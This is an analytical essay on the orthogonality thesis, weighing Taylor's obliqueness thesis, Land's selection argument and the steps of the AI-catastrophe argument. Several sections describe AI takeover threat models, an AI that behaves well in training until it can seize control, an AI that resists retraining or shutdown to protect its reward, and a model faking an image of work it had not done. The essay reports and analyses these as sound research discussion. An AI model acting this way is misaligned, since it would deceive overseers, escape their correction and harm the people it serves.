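If an agent had random desires over complete histories, stored steps would be almost useless. In the 12-step example, each of the 531,441 plans would have its own random value, and the best plan would be equally likely to start with any of the 19,683 possible sequences of nine steps. Reuse therefore requires goals, such as making paperclips, that depend mainly on results and not on every detail of how the agent achieves them. Random desires of this kind are as patternless as nearly all the yes-or-no objectives on the switchboard, so they are poor evidence about goals that an agent could store or understand.

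Gallow also points out that, for ordinary goals, having more options makes deciding take more effort. Suppose each option has a random value between 0 and 1. The best of *n* options is then worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so ten options give 0.91 and 100 give 0.99. If examining an option reduces the agent's net value by 0.01, an agent that examines all its options does best with nine, which give it a net value of 0.81 on average. Examining 100 options would subtract 1, slightly more than the best one is worth on average. The agent could examine only some of them, but it would need a heuristic to choose which, unless it picked at random.

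### The work that remains for each goal

Shared subgoals shorten only the common part of a plan. For many practical goals, the rest is fairly easy. An agent that already has a metalworking factory, a power supply and skilled engineers doesn't need much more search to make paperclips instead of screws.

For a needle goal, nearly all the work is in the steps that other goals don't share. Suppose a search for the one rewarded setting of a 20-switch board replaces the last three steps of the 12-step plan. That search takes about 524,000 trials on average. The nine shared steps account for less than 4% of the total work for the first goal, and storing them saves less than 4% of the work for each later goal.

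Inverting a hash is a more extreme case. Money, electricity and computers are useful for it, and an agent could acquire them with methods it had learned for other goals. But it would still have to guess inputs, and with a billion times as much computing power, its best result would gain only about 30 of the 512 leading zeros it needs.

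## Whether limited agents are suited to some goals more than others

Shared subgoals, world models and planning methods reduce the work a new goal requires, but a limited agent might still be better suited to some goals than others. Jessica Taylor defends a version of this idea in *The Obliqueness Thesis*.

The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. At one extreme, an agent's intelligence makes no difference to what it wants. At the other, which Taylor calls the diagonality thesis, final goals converge on a single goal as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's goals, but not toward one inevitable goal.

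Taylor argues against convergence on the grounds that even ideal reasoning leaves some choices open, such as how much to value each outcome and what probability to give untestable claims. The logical induction algorithm illustrates the middle position. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. If no proof can settle a statement, its probability can end up almost anywhere, but the algorithm keeps adjusting it to fit the probabilities of other statements.

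Taylor very roughly guesses that goals are 3 degrees away from full convergence, and a commenter guesses 60. Taylor admits that it is unclear what such a number would mean. Taylor's arguments are more informative, especially those that depend on limited computing power. They mainly challenge the strong orthogonality thesis, since Taylor accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible.

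### Consistent preferences take computation

In standard decision theory, an ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected score under its objective, which is called a utility function. Taylor's argument from this ideal has four steps:

1. In a complex environment, no feasible amount of computation is enough to find that action.
2. Less intelligent agents therefore have preferences that don't fit any utility function well.
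3. Inconsistent preferences are costly, so very intelligent agents tend to get rid of them.
4. Some kinds of values therefore go naturally with low intelligence and others with high intelligence, which contradicts the strong thesis.

To see why inconsistency is harmful, suppose an agent is choosing between three plans for a paperclip factory. It can't predict how many paperclips each would produce, so of any two plans, it prefers the one that ranks higher on at least two of three criteria.

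| Plan | Materials | Labour | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A limited agent might prefer plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A. If it will give up one paperclip each time it swaps its plan for one it prefers, a trader can return it to its original plan in three swaps, with three fewer paperclips. A more intelligent agent could calculate each plan's output and refuse the swaps.

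Whether its goal has changed depends on how the weaker agent worked. If it already had a separate rule that more paperclips are better, the goal is the same and only the shortcut has improved. But if those three preferences were all it had, further thought would change what it wants, because it can become consistent only by reversing one of them. Its old preferences don't determine which one, so its favourite plan could then be A, B or C.

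Taylor's argument is therefore strong for agents without an explicit objective, which probably include people. It is weak for a paperclip maximiser, because consistency restricts the form of an agent's preferences but not their content, so wanting paperclips can be as consistent as wanting happiness.

One commenter objected that people often have goals they can't achieve, so a weak agent could have a utility function without being able to maximise it. Taylor conceded that tractability might be too narrow a framing, and instead gave the example of animals that can't do mathematics and so won't value mathematical beauty. This example concerns a limit on which goals an agent can represent, which Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis already allows for by requiring goals of feasible complexity.

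The evidence from language models is mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argued that larger and more capable models have more coherent values, as Taylor's argument would suggest. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compared 16 models and found no support for this. One test checked whether a model's preferences kept moving in the same direction as a quantity in the options increased. On average they did so in only 58.1% of cases, although the overall trend was usually right. Some small models did about as well as a version of GPT-5.4, and the best score in the GPT-5.4 family came from a Mini version. All these models are far from ideal reasoners, so the results reveal little about reasoners that are close to ideal.

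### Goals stated in concepts that the agent outgrows

An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories that its world model contains. Taylor argues that more intelligent agents develop more realistic ontologies, and that a goal is most naturally stated in terms of some ontology. If so, an agent's intelligence affects its goal through the concepts it uses. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc pointed out that a goal may not be well defined after the agent's ontology changes, and that the agent must resolve this before it can plan.

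Suppose an agent wants as many of its 20 switches as possible to be on. It has only ever seen them at 0 or 10, but then discovers that they are dimmers with positions from 0 to 10. Each step up takes one unit of power, and the agent has 60 units. How it should set the dimmers depends on what "on" now means.

| What counts as "on" | One of the best settings | Switches "on" |
|---|---|---|
| Any position above 0 | All 20 switches at 3 | 20 |
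| 5 or higher | 12 switches at 5 | 12 |
| Only 10 | 6 switches at 10 | 6 |

All three rules agree with the old goal in every case the agent had considered, so the old goal can't determine which one is right.

Some discoveries are harmless. If the agent learned that each switch contains a spring, "on" would still mean the same thing. Taylor accepts that a new ontology causes no trouble if it only adds detail to the old one, but notes that advances in physics have not worked that way. An agent could choose the translation that distorts its old concepts least, but Taylor replies that choosing how to measure distortion seems to be a matter of preference, not rationality.

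Taylor may well be right that reasoning alone can't settle the choice, but that doesn't make the agent inefficient. It can pick a rule quickly, and checking 20 dimmers against that rule is about as easy as checking 20 switches. Its goal has changed slightly, but it can pursue a goal of that kind as well as before.

The comparison Yudkowsky uses to define the strong thesis supports the same conclusion. An agent that aliens pay for paperclips also has to adapt when its concepts change, because it must predict what the aliens will accept as a paperclip. Taylor agrees that the paid agent has this problem and treats it as further evidence that intelligence and goals are entangled. But because both agents face the problem, it doesn't put the one that wants paperclips for their own sake at a disadvantage. That agent may even have the easier task, since it only has to decide what counts as a paperclip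 and can't lose a payment by guessing wrong.

### Goals that reuse existing concepts

Taylor also argues that goals are cheaper to represent if they reuse parts of an agent's existing mental machinery. Let *A* stand for an agent's abilities, including its world model, and *G* for its goal. As before, *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes something. Taylor reads the strong thesis as implying roughly that

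$$K(A,G) \approx K(A) + K(G)$$

If the goal uses concepts that the agent already has, a shorter description is possible:

$$K(A,G) \approx K(A) + K(G \mid A)$$

Here *K(G | A)* is the number of bits needed to specify the goal once *A* is available. It can be far smaller than *K(G)*, so Taylor is right that the simple sum fails for some combinations.

However, *K(G | A)* can never be much larger than *K(G)*, because a program can always describe the goal from scratch. Reuse therefore makes some goals easier to describe without making any goal harder to describe than it is by itself. This is consistent with the strong thesis as Yudkowsky words it, which rules out only extra difficulty.

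The discount also affects which agents are likely much more than how efficiently they run. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to define a paperclip from scratch. An agent that already has a million concepts, including paperclips, can specify that one with 20 bits. An agent without the concept needs all 10,000 bits, which is a trivial 1,250 bytes of memory. But if each extra bit halved an agent's probability, the agent that already had the concept would be 2^9,980 times as likely. This number is not a forecast, because real training doesn't select programs strictly by length.

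Reuse doesn't clearly count against paperclips either. Any agent that can predict what happens in offices and factories already needs the concept of a paperclip. As a world model grows, it should contain more ready-made concepts, so more goals should become simple to state. Taylor's argument about changing ontologies counts against this, since some of the old concepts may stop fitting. Taylor suspects that paperclips fit best at around human-level intelligence and become a less natural category above it.

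### The claim that narrow goals lose

The philosopher Nick Land, whose blog posts Taylor reviewed in *Book Review Xenosystems*, goes further than Taylor and holds that goals converge on intelligence itself. In his view, every final value in nature began as a means to something else, and intelligence is the means that improves all other means.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* turns this into an argument about competition. It grants that an agent with a narrow goal can do research and gather resources as means to that goal. But it argues that keeping the goal takes effort, and that agents valuing intelligence for its own sake avoid that effort and so tend to win. According to the essay, a paperclip maximiser has to do at least five things:

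- Learn enough science and strategy to outcompete everyone else.
- Keep the concept of a paperclip meaningful as its ontology changes.
- Go on wanting paperclips after discovering that it does so only by an accident of training.
- Resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive.
- Defend itself against rivals that pursue power and capability directly.

An agent that values only intelligence still has to learn science and defend itself, as any ambitious agent does. It also has to keep its concepts meaningful, because "intelligence" is no easier to define than "paperclip". One commenter pointed out that such an agent has to choose among endlessly many ways to become more intelligent. The essay's case therefore depends mainly on the paperclip agent's continuing to want paperclips and resisting changes to its motives.

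The essay cites humans as evidence that goals don't stay narrow. Evolution gave them drives for food, status and exploration, and they went on to build particle colliders and study abstract mathematics. This example fits Taylor's point that the preferences of agents without an explicit objective can develop in many directions. It is weaker evidence that goals would broaden in an agent that checks its plans against a definite objective.

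### Valuing research only as a means

Yudkowsky had already answered the worry that a paperclip maximiser would lack curiosity. Anyone who says that it would neglect electromagnetism, for example, is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does. If the agent can judge how useful the research is at least as well as the critic can, it will do the research. It can also wait until late in the competition to put any resources into paperclips, so making them need not put it behind.

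This reply is convincing for a highly capable agent but less so for a limited one, which may not foresee what research will be useful. Number theory had few practical uses for centuries before it became important in cryptography, but a curious agent would have studied it anyway. However, a paperclip maximiser could adopt the rule "do a lot of basic research by default", because research has often been unexpectedly useful. Following this rule takes about as little computation as curiosity does, and the agent can drop the rule when it stops helping.

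The essay responds that good behaviour today doesn't show that the agent's motives will survive reflection and competition. Yudkowsky answers that an agent judges changes to itself by its present goal. In his example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders. Land, as quoted in the discussion of *Book Review Xenosystems*, imagines a harder case, in which the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. If he refuses, he may fall behind someone who accepts. A commenter replied that he could, for example, look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to change his values. That search would take time and might find nothing as powerful, so keeping a goal could put an agent at a disadvantage.

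Discovering that a goal arose by accident doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to abandon it. People know that evolution produced their love for their children, and they go on loving them. A more plausible danger to the goal comes from within the agent. Taylor describes a mind in which a simple component scores possible futures while the other components grow more intelligent, develop their own drives and learn to work around it. This might become harder to prevent as the agent improves.

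Yudkowsky concedes that special difficulty in continuing to pursue a goal would contradict the thesis. The essay's argument is therefore relevant if this difficulty affects nearly every goal except intelligence and no possible design avoids it. The essay gives reasons to expect the difficulty in competitive settings but doesn't show that every design would face it.

Several commenters complained that the essay attacks a claim nobody made, since defenders of the thesis accept that competition produces some goals more often than others. They are right about the thesis, but some people do misread it. In an informal poll quoted in the discussion of the essay, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals.

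In *Book Review Xenosystems*, Taylor sympathises with much of Land's view but finds his argument weak as a case against the theoretical possibility of a paperclip maximiser, and is not convinced that he has refuted Yudkowsky. Taylor also suggests that agents devoted to thinking may be less ready for combat, partly because they hesitate to attack without strong evidence that the other side doesn't think. Taylor expects enough thought to overcome this eventually, but a thinker could lose before then. Another commenter argued that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence an agent doesn't need, and the eventual winners might be simple machines that spread quickly. Others replied that intelligence also helps agents obtain energy, as it has for humans. Selection favours whatever wins, and neither side has shown that the winners would value intelligence for its own sake.

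### How large the cost would have to be

An agent might have to do extra work to translate its goal into new concepts, and the amount of work might be fixed or grow with the agent's capability. Whether this puts the agent at a competitive disadvantage also depends on how much work its rivals have to do.

Suppose two agents repeatedly double their resources, and that the agent with a narrow goal loses a share *s* of its resources at each doubling while its rival loses a share *r*. After *n* doublings, the ratio of their resources is

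$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1-s_i}{1-r_i}$$

The table assumes that the rival loses nothing.

| Cost of keeping the narrow goal | Resources relative to the rival after 10 doublings | After 50 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, once | 95% | 95% |
| 0.1% at every doubling | 99% | 95% |
| 5% at every doubling | 60% | 8% |
| 0.2% at the first doubling, 0.4% at the second, and so on | 90% | 7% |

Fifty doublings multiply an agent's resources by about 10^15, so even a loss that recurs throughout a very long period of growth can be harmless if it is small. If the rival loses just as much, perhaps because it has to make sure that its own successors still value intelligence, the narrow agent doesn't fall behind. The competition might also end early if an agent with a narrow goal takes control before these pressures have much effect. The essay acknowledges this possibility but argues that such an agent would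 still need to think hard to keep control. The agent could do that thinking as a means to making paperclips, though, so this argument again depends on how much the agent loses by keeping its goal.

Each conclusion would need its own evidence. To test for a fixed overhead, researchers could give an agent a goal, change the concepts it needs to describe its environment, and measure the extra computation it uses to regain its earlier performance on the goal. Repeating this with more capable agents would show whether the overhead takes up a growing share of their resources. That share might shrink, since more capable agents should also be better at translating the goal into new concepts. To test for a competitive disadvantage, researchers would have to let agents with different goals but equal starting resources compete while improving themselves. According to the essay, which names similar tests,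 it would be evidence against the argument if agents with rigid goals routinely beat agents that optimise for intelligence.

The closest measurement is probably in *Utility Engineering*, which found that language models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger. This looks like the convergence that Land predicts, but the paper suggests that the models' overlapping training data may be responsible. *Utility Engineering* also measured which preferences the models had acquired, not how much computation they would need to keep a goal that someone had given them, which nobody seems to have measured.

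## Which goals the argument for AI catastrophe depends on

Yudkowsky uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that people could build a benevolent advanced AI, but also that they could fail, and that an AI with the wrong goal would not become benevolent by itself. Neither claim requires a single planner that could serve both kinds of goal.

### Where the argument uses the thesis

Recent versions of the argument appear in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in MIRI's *The Problem*. In outline, it has five steps:

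1. Companies will build AI that is far more capable than people and persistently pursues long-term goals.
2. High intelligence will not by itself give this AI good goals.
3. Current training methods will probably give it goals that its developers did not intend.
4. For many of those goals, taking resources and control from people is a good strategy.
5. The AI will be capable enough to succeed, and people will not survive.

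Only step 2 is the orthogonality thesis. *Orthogonality*, a supplement on the book's website, presents the thesis as a reply to the intuition that a superintelligent machine would find a pointless goal stupid and choose a better one. Its example is an AI that makes tiny titanium cubes. The AI could pass an ethics exam and still choose whichever action produced the most cubes, which is the same argument Yudkowsky makes about aliens who pay for paperclips. The supplement adds that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to give an AI any particular goal, so step 3 needs its own evidence.

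Efficiency matters in steps 4 and 5. An AI that plans badly for its goal is less likely to see that taking control would help, or to succeed if it tries.

The risk from one such AI is a sum over the goals it might end up with:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_{G} P(G)\,P(\text{catastrophe} \mid G)$$

Here *P(G)* is the chance that training produces goal *G*, and the second factor is the chance that an AI with that goal causes a catastrophe. One goal can make the total large if it is harmful, tractable and likely, but so can many goals that are each unlikely. If 10,000 harmful goals each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of arising, there would be a 10% chance that the AI had one of them.

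### Seven goals compared

| Goal | Harmful if pursued competently? | Tractable? | Likely to arise from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making paperclips | Yes | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Maximising a reward signal | Yes, if the AI cares about the distant future | Yes | Plausible |
| Gaining influence | Yes | Yes, though rivals make it harder | Plausible |
| Maximising a company's profit | Yes, without firm limits | Yes | Plausible |
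| Inverting hashes | Yes, because it could use unlimited resources | No, but gathering computers is | Very unlikely |
| Finding a secret needle setting | Not on a small board | Only on a small board | Very unlikely |
| Human flourishing | Not if the AI understands it well enough | Partly | Disputed |

An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible could use nearly all the metal and energy on Earth, and making paperclips is ordinary manufacturing. But no developer wants such an AI, and Alignment Forum's *Paperclip Maximizer* explains that the example is useful partly because nobody is likely to build one.

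An AI that wanted its reward signal to stay high forever would have a reason to stop people from changing the signal or switching it off. An AI that cared only about its score on the current task might cheat and then stop, which is a much smaller problem. Wanting permanently high reward is a tractable goal even under Christiano's hypothesis, in which an agent that modifies itself might be able to keep only goals that depend directly on its sensory data. It is less clear whether training would produce this goal. Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that earns reward, but the AI need not want reward for its own sake. MIRI expects training to produce unpredictable substitutes for its targets, just as evolution gave people a taste for sweet and fatty food instead of a desire to spread their genes.

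People and organisations already pursue influence with some success. An AI might come to value influence because influence helped with many training tasks, or might seek it only as a step toward some other long-term goal. The argument works in either case.

Companies pursue profit within laws that they can't easily escape, but a sufficiently capable AI might find it easier to control regulators than to obey them. A company's accounts measure its profit, and many owners would tell an AI to increase it, but following that instruction is different from having profit as a final goal. Goals other than profit can be dangerous too. *The technical alignment problem* argues that even wanting to invent a better solar cell could lead an AI to escape human control and gather resources.

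An AI that wanted to invert a hash would almost certainly fail, but it could still do great damage by taking over computers and power stations to make more guesses. An AI with an intractable goal is therefore not necessarily safe, because the harmful part of its plan may be tractable. The needle on a 20-switch board is harmless, but a needle among several hundred switches would be much like the hash. Training can't reward an AI for a result it never reaches, so an AI is unlikely to develop the goal of inverting the hash or finding the larger needle unless someone tells it to.

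Yudkowsky's test for benevolence is whether people could say how to be nice to someone if offered a billion dollars to do it, and they often could. But an AI with a slightly mistaken idea of human flourishing might do harm, and people disagree about whether current training can produce a good enough idea of it.

Reward, influence and profit are therefore better candidates than paperclips for the goal that the argument needs.

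### Whether the argument uses two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI needs general intelligence, like a human's but greater. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A generally intelligent agent can also think about whether its ends are good, as people do, and might give up a harmful one.

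Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. These thoughts go far beyond the rules of Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of them couldn't also conclude that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal.

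In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider this conclusion without accepting it. Intelligence helps an agent reject false statements as well as discover true ones. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the conclusion is false, because it assumes that other things, including the number of wins, stay equal. If "bad" means "increases suffering", the program can agree that it is true and still have no reason to care.

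A paperclip maximiser would judge a new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, so it would usually keep the goal it has. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI orders the maximiser to change its goal to preserving ecosystems. The more powerful AI will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser obeys, and will otherwise destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

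In the formula *U(M(a))*, the dangerous AI considers a much wider range of actions *a* than an ordinary Go program but scores their results with the same objective *U*. MIRI's example of a fixed goal with flexible plans is the chess program Stockfish, which always aims to win but changes its plans whenever its opponent blocks them. There is therefore a principled distinction between finding many ways to reach one goal and accepting any goal. The argument for catastrophe depends only on an agent that can do the first, which is a weaker requirement.

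Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that intelligent agents can have stable final goals. He thinks it would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn, and if knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. People would then be safe only if morality favoured their survival. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, for example, an AI might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

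He also describes an intermediate possibility, in which an AI's goals change over time but settle into one of a limited number of stable ones. Developers would then have to start the AI close enough to a good one.

Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger for agents without an explicit objective, since reflection can change what they want. Such agents might include language models as well as people. But the changes might not be improvements. Müller and Cannon also accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage, so their conclusion is less reassuring than it first appears.

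### From possible goals to likely ones

Another common criticism is that writers show that an AI *could* have a harmful goal and then assume that it probably *would*. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls the two claims logical and empirical orthogonality. The criticism is fair when someone cites the orthogonality thesis as evidence that AI will probably be hostile, but Armstrong was more careful. He wrote that the first AIs would come from particular teams whose methods would probably aim at a narrow part of the space of goals, and that the thesis was mainly a warning to those teams not to rely on intelligence alone.

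People who accept the thesis can reach very different estimates of the danger, depending mostly on how they judge the argument's other steps. Häggström puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at around 10%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively.

MIRI supports step 3 partly by pointing out that most possible goals would be very bad for people. It compares good outcomes to winning lottery tickets, which are rare even though nobody knows which tickets will win. But training does not select goals with equal probability, the way a lottery selects tickets. Counting all possible goals equally would also give nearly all the weight to patternless goals, which no AI could store. So the claim needs to be about the goals that training tends to produce.

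A 2022 experiment described in *IABIED Book Review* gives some direct evidence about those goals. Researchers trained an AI to play a game called CoinRun, rewarding it for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely collected the coin. During training, "reach the coin", "reach the end", "reach something yellow" and "reach something round" all earned the same reward. More varied training would have ruled out some of these goals, but no finite set of examples can rule out every alternative.

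This shows that training can produce an unintended goal in a capable agent. It doesn't show that such goals are close to random, which is what *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues. The essay cites a 1908 newspaper story about a dog that pushed children into the Seine to "rescue" them and earn beefsteak. The dog's behaviour was terrible, but its goal was closely related to the reward, just as the end of the level was closely related to the coin.

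*Where I'm at with AI risk* accepts the orthogonality thesis but asks why an AI would learn a goal compatible with killing everyone when training would heavily penalise any such behaviour. MIRI answers that an AI with a bad goal could behave well until it had a real opportunity to take control, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence about its goal.

That answer explains how a bad goal could survive training, but not why the AI would have one. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives a reason to expect better goals. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, so training can build motives out of them. Evolution could not use the concept of genes to make people want to spread their genes, because their ancestors had no such concept. The essay still treats strange motives as a serious possibility, but denies that every flaw in an AI's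 motives would lead to disaster.

### Many specialised systems instead of one agent

Step 1 depends on the most capable AI pursuing long-term goals. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In what he called comprehensive AI services, many systems would each perform bounded tasks, such as designing a component or testing a program. Some of the services would develop new ones. Together they could match the abilities of a superintelligent agent, although none would need a goal for the future of the world. If specialising is usually more efficient, as Millidge argues, competition might lead developers to build AI this way.

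MIRI replies that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Unexpected obstacles keep disrupting plans, and an AI succeeds only if it keeps finding new ways around them. Armstrong adds that a closely linked society of less intelligent AIs could act as a single "superorganism" with almost any goal. Similarly, a company can pursue profit even though its accountants, engineers and salespeople have different skills.

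Specialised skills therefore don't prevent a system from having a harmful overall goal, so the safety of Drexler's proposal depends on whether people or an AI coordinate the services. If people choose the tasks and check the results, the main dangers are misuse and mistakes. An AI coordinator's goal matters even if the AI has little specialised skill itself, because it can use the services.

Several powerful AIs might also restrain one another. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* describes a scenario in which they uphold existing laws and property rights out of self-interest, so that no single AI can take over. But the AIs would have to find it worthwhile to include people in this arrangement. MIRI points out that people stopped needing horses for work once they had cars, and that a stronger party stops trading when it can gain more by force.

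### Whether benevolent goals are harder to pursue

Goals that respect human interests might be harder to pursue than crude ones, either because they include more constraints or because success is harder to measure.

Constraints can never raise the best achievable score on a crude measure such as profit, if the same actions always have the same results. If *A* is the set of all available plans and *B* is the set of permitted ones, then

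$$\max_{a \in B} U(M(a)) \le \max_{a \in A} U(M(a))$$

But a rule can lower the best possible score and also make the search easier. Suppose the agent wants as many of its 20 switches on as possible, but a rule requires ten particular switches to stay off. The best score falls from 20 to 10, and the switch-by-switch method needs 11 trials instead of 21. Other rules make the search harder. If a random plan has an even chance of meeting each of ten independent rules, only one plan in 1,024 meets them all.

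A rule against stealing may resemble the first kind, because an agent can often discard a plan as soon as it includes a theft. A rule against causing serious harm is harder to check, since the agent has to predict remote effects. Constraints can also have benefits the formula leaves out. People are more willing to help an agent they trust, so a reputation for obeying the rules may improve the results of the same actions.

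The difficulty of measuring success is probably more important. A company can calculate its profit from its accounts, but no instrument measures human flourishing. An AI that searches for plans that score highly on an imperfect measure may find plans that exploit the measure's errors, much as GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom design it had not properly modelled.

This would not contradict the strong orthogonality thesis, because a person paid to promote flourishing would face the same difficulty. But it would strengthen the argument for catastrophe. An AI with a crude goal could have an advantage over an equally intelligent benevolent one, and developers might create AI that was excellent at making money before they could create one that was good at judging whether people were better off.

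The disadvantage may not be large. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope disagrees with Yudkowsky's view that even a simple goal such as duplicating a strawberry would be very hard to give an AI. Pope argues that it may be easier to start with broader, more human-like goals, because there is much more data about people balancing many goals than about anyone pursuing just one. But his argument concerns how easily an AI could acquire benevolent goals, not how efficiently it could pursue them.

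A safe AI also doesn't have to maximise human flourishing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which is a lower standard than being fit to rule the world. An AI that designs a bridge on request and accepts being switched off has a much easier objective than one that must decide what is best for everyone.

### If agents are efficient only at familiar goals

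Learned skills carry over best to goals that resemble the ones an agent trained on. If capable agents were efficient only at such goals, they would probably be bad at pursuing very strange ones. But training is most likely to produce familiar goals. An AI usually acquires an unintended goal because pursuing it earned reward, so it has already practised. The CoinRun agent, for example, was good at reaching the end of the level because it had done so throughout training.

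Developers don't deliberately reward AI for taking control from people, so an AI might be excellent at running a company but poor at overcoming a government that was trying to stop it. How much this would protect people depends on how closely the two tasks are related. Negotiating, finding security flaws and managing money are all useful for taking control, and developers have commercial reasons to train AI to do them.

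A close link between goals and skills would also make a bad goal harder to correct. Developers would have to retrain the AI, and it might lose some abilities in the process. MIRI expects a sufficiently capable AI to resist retraining, because a new goal would interfere with achieving its current one. On the other hand, someone who stole a well-behaved AI would find it harder to use it for an unrelated harmful purpose.

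An AI trained mainly to raise profits and pass automatic tests would therefore become efficient at those kinds of goals. To make it equally good at helping people, developers would need many tasks that reward real help, which are among the hardest to score.
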